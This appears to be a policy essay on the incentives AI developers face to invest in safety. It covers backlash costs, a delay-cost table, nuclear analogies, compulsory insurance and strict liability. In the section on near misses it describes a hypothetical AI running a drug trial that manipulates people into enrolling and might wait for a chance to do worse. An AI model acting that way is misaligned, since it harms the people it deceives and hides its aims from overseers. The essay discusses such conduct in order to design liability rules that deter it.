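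AI industry bodies will probably not penalize their members. The leading developers have an association, the Frontier Model Forum, which Trout sees as a possible beginning of something like INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, though with a very long way to go. Competitors find it hard to trust one another, and sharing liability does not seem to be enough to overcome that. American reactor owners had been liable for one another's accidents since 1975, but they created no joint safety body until after Three Mile Island. This prediction would be wrong if the forum expelled a member for poor safety or reported one to a regulator.

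Safety spending will rise after incidents and then fade, as it did among drillers after the Exxon Valdez spill and at Facebook after the 2020 election. The measures OpenAI introduced in autumn 2026 are a good test of this prediction. If the company still keeps its most advanced training off the live internet at the end of 2027, after a year without a serious incident, it will look weak.

The last prediction is that when political pressure rises, companies' lobbying should grow by a larger percentage than their safety staff, unless a regulator can block their models. The prediction that they will spend more in total on lobbying than on prevention is probably false already, because what OpenAI or Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in 2025 would pay for only a handful of safety researchers. Outsiders cannot properly test the prediction about growth until companies publish how many people work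 on safety, since only the lobbying figures are public.

### What a month's delay is worth

A rough calculation shows when fear of backlash would justify holding back a new model. If the newest models bring in 80% of the $17.0 billion that Anthropic took in during the third quarter of 2026, they earn about $4.5 billion a month. A month's delay would cost at most that much in sales, since many customers would use the older models in the meantime.

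Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, their first day of trading, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed just above $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), which implies a value of about $1.75 trillion. A backlash that destroyed a tenth of this would cost shareholders $175 billion, so a delay costing $4.5 billion pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of the backlash by at least 2.6 percentage points. The table changes one assumption at a time.

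| Assumption | Cost of the delay | Loss from the disaster | Fall in the chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $4.5 billion | $175 billion | 2.6 points |
| The company is worth half as much | $4.5 billion | $87.5 billion | 5.2 points |
| The backlash destroys half the company's value | $4.5 billion | $875 billion | 0.5 points |
| No backlash, but $20 billion in damages | $4.5 billion | $20 billion | 23 points |
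| The delay also costs 1% of the company's value, through customers who leave for good | $22 billion | $175 billion | 12.6 points |

A company that feared only a $20 billion court award, and not backlash, would almost never wait. Even with the fear of backlash, a month's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of disaster by 2.6 points, which is a lot. Suppose there is a 50% chance in the coming year of a disaster that turns the public against AI, and that Anthropic's models would cause one such disaster in ten. Anthropic's share of the risk is then 5 points, and a month of extra testing would have to remove about half of it. That is plausible for a model with a known and serious defect, but not as a routine precaution.

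Losing customers to a competitor matters even more. An executive who believes that the first company to build a much more capable AI will take most of the market would estimate the loss at far more than 1%, and no company that expected such a loss would wait alone. A law that made every company wait would remove that part of the cost of waiting.

### Conscience, small numbers and customers

One objection is that AI company leaders fear the harm itself, so the size of the backlash hardly matters. Weil notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Trout takes such beliefs seriously but finds them less reassuring, because someone who thinks the winner of the AI race will decide humanity's future has a powerful reason to win it.

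Well-intentioned companies can also make fatal mistakes, and the more companies there are, the more likely it is that at least one will. This is known as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that five equally conscientious companies each have a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases such a model is 23%, and with ten companies it is 40%. In practice, companies use similar tests and would tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers these figures somewhat. Conscience probably makes each company more careful, but companies still need to check one another.

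AI companies may also cooperate on safety as nuclear operators did, because a few large companies build the most advanced models and all of them would suffer from one company's disaster. This is the most hopeful comparison, but electricity companies were rarely rivals, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers. Some AI models can also be freely downloaded, which has no equivalent in nuclear power. The makers of these models, many of them outside the United States, could cause the backlash without ever taking part in the large companies' safety efforts.

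Customers punish lapses, and that may be enough to make companies prevent some accidents. Trout distinguishes accidents that hurt customers from those that hurt strangers. If a company's coding agent brings down a client's systems, the client can leave, which gives the company a reason to prevent such failures. This incentive is weaker when customers cannot judge the risk in advance, although several insurers now sell cover for AI errors, which could help a careful company show that its product is reliable. After a disaster that mainly hurts strangers, customers leave only if they share the public's anger or fear the same thing will happen to them.

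### How much penalties change behaviour

Tsoy's 2026 model of AI suppliers and the businesses that build on them covers only everyday errors, but it shows how safety work responds to penalties. A business in the model loses b/n^β to accidents for each unit it produces, where n is the amount of safety training its AI has had, b reflects the fines and lost reputation that accidents bring, and β measures how quickly training reduces them. As long as the business does some of the training itself, the total amount comes out at

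n = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where A measures how much the business's profit depends on its costs, and λ is the price of a unit of training. If β is 1, the formula is a square root. Penalties would then have to be four times as large to double the training and halve the accidents. Fear of loss still works in this model, but each further increase achieves less.

In the model, the businesses as a group would sometimes be willing to pay the supplier to make its AI safer for all of them. But each one negotiates its own fee, so nobody pays for the common benefit, and the AI stays less safe than they would like. Tsoy found that a legal minimum standard, for either the supplier or the businesses, never reduced safety, though a very strict one could make the AI unprofitable and lead firms to give it up.

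### When compulsory insurance works

Insurance can make a company careless, because someone else pays for its accidents. Trout asks when an insurer's efforts, such as inspections and lower prices for careful customers, outweigh this effect. He works for a company that insures AI products, though it did not fund the study. He concludes that insurance is most likely to improve safety when it covers rare disasters that hurt strangers. Research on pollution supports this. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution has sometimes led firms to pollute more, while insurance against catastrophes such as oil spills seems to have reduced them.

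Trout had expected the main problem to be that AI companies were judgment-proof, meaning they couldn't pay the damages they might owe. He changed his mind after comparing their finances with $20 billion, roughly the most that insurers could cover for one company. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay that much, though he thought it would probably bankrupt several start-ups. Some of those start-ups have since grown much richer. Anthropic was worth about $60 billion when he wrote, and its November share sale alone raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Trout thinks the race for customers and the industry's shared reputation matter more than whether companies can pay, and that companies do too little safety research because competitors can copy the results.

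Almost nobody sells insurance against an AI catastrophe. Ordinary policies exclude war-like acts, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure. EconoFact reports that in 2025 OpenAI could not buy as much cover as it might need, and that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "no single insurer" may be able to cover a catastrophe, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*. Insurers including AIG have asked regulators to let them limit their liability for mistakes made by chatbots and AI agents. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, hopes that insurers' caution will push companies towards better safety standards, as it did with computer security in the 2010s. This may work on businesses that use AI, because they need the cover, but the largest developers can do without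 it.

Trout therefore wants a law that requires insurance, and he thinks its design would decide whether it does any good.

| Feature | A law that would achieve little | A law that could work |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and users of AI | The few developers of the most advanced models |
| What the policy covers | Many kinds of harm, most of them small | Named catastrophes |
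| Amount of cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Allowed | Not allowed for the named catastrophes |
| Who may provide it | Anyone, including an insurer that the company owns | Only financially strong outside insurers |

He expects insurers to charge 6% to 10% of the amount covered on policies of a few hundred million dollars, and to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. The government would therefore encourage AI companies to set up their own mutual insurer, as nuclear operators did. If the companies failed to agree, the government would force ordinary insurers to share the risk. A mutual could also let competitors inspect one another without breaking antitrust law.

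The price of insurance alone would not change much. Even at a premium of 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, little more than a day of Anthropic's revenue. The insurer's main power would be to refuse cover to a company that could not legally operate without it. This could stop releases, but only as far as the government was willing to enforce the law. Insurance also does not guarantee safety, since Three Mile Island had liability insurance before its accident. Trout replies that an investor-owned company sold that insurance, and that mutuals are better at getting their members to act together.

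### The case for stricter liability

Weil argues that American negligence law is too lenient for AI because it doesn't hold a company liable if it took reasonable care. If a developer runs the usual safety checks and a criminal then gets around them, the developer will probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards would fail. He would apply strict liability to advanced AI, as the law does to keeping a tiger or blasting with dynamite, so the developer would pay for the harm however careful it had been.

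Strict liability has an advantage over backlash because only the company that caused the harm pays. It also gives a company a reason to do more on safety than its competitors. Under negligence, courts tend to compare a company with normal practice in its industry, so an insurer that covered every AI developer could save money by keeping that practice undemanding. Trout gives this as one reason to combine compulsory insurance with strict liability.

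Lawmakers and courts have mostly moved the other way. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how American product liability, though still called strict, has drifted towards negligence for faulty designs and warnings. The European Commission has dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive. *Law Proofing the Future* still considers strict liability for physical harm possible and perhaps desirable, because lawsuits would cost less. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) goes further than Weil. By analogy with chemical makers that pollute water, it considers making it a crime under British law for developers to create agents that endanger society, even if the developers were not careless. It concedes that developers may already be trying to prevent such harm.

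Weil argues that strict liability would slow useful work only where the expected harm came close to the benefits, which is where society should want caution. This argument works if courts estimate harm accurately and companies can pay. He also accepts that liability gives no company a reason to pay for safety research that helps everyone, does little about harms with long chains of causes, and might lead developers to move to countries with weaker laws.

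### Catastrophes too large to punish

Some harms would make even the richest company judgment-proof. If an AI system killed a million people and a court valued each life at $10 million, the harm would be $10 trillion, more than five times Anthropic's value at the end of its first day of trading. Backlash has the same limit, because it can't cost a company more than it is worth. If a catastrophe destroyed the courts or killed everyone, nobody would be left to punish the company.

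Weil's answer is to punish near misses. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial, fails to find enough volunteers honestly and manipulates people into taking part. Some of them suffer serious side effects and sue. The harm is small enough to compensate, but the deceit suggests that a more capable system might wait for a better chance to do something far worse. Weil would make the company pay punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked as well as for the harm it did.

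This works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. With 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, Weil says, punitive damages could account for a harm 1,000 times as large as the most that insurers can cover. If that limit is $20 billion, accounting for a $10 trillion catastrophe would take 500 near misses, each of which reached a court and led to the maximum penalty. Ten near misses would account for only 2% of the harm. Courts would also have to estimate the size of a disaster that never happened, and no one yet has a reliable way to do that.

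Punishing near misses would also give companies a reason to hide them, as fear of lawsuits may already do offshore. Ordinary strict liability creates less of this incentive, because a company that must pay whether or not it was careless gains less by destroying evidence that it knew of a danger. Punitive damages would restore the incentive, and most near misses inside an AI company are visible only to its own staff.
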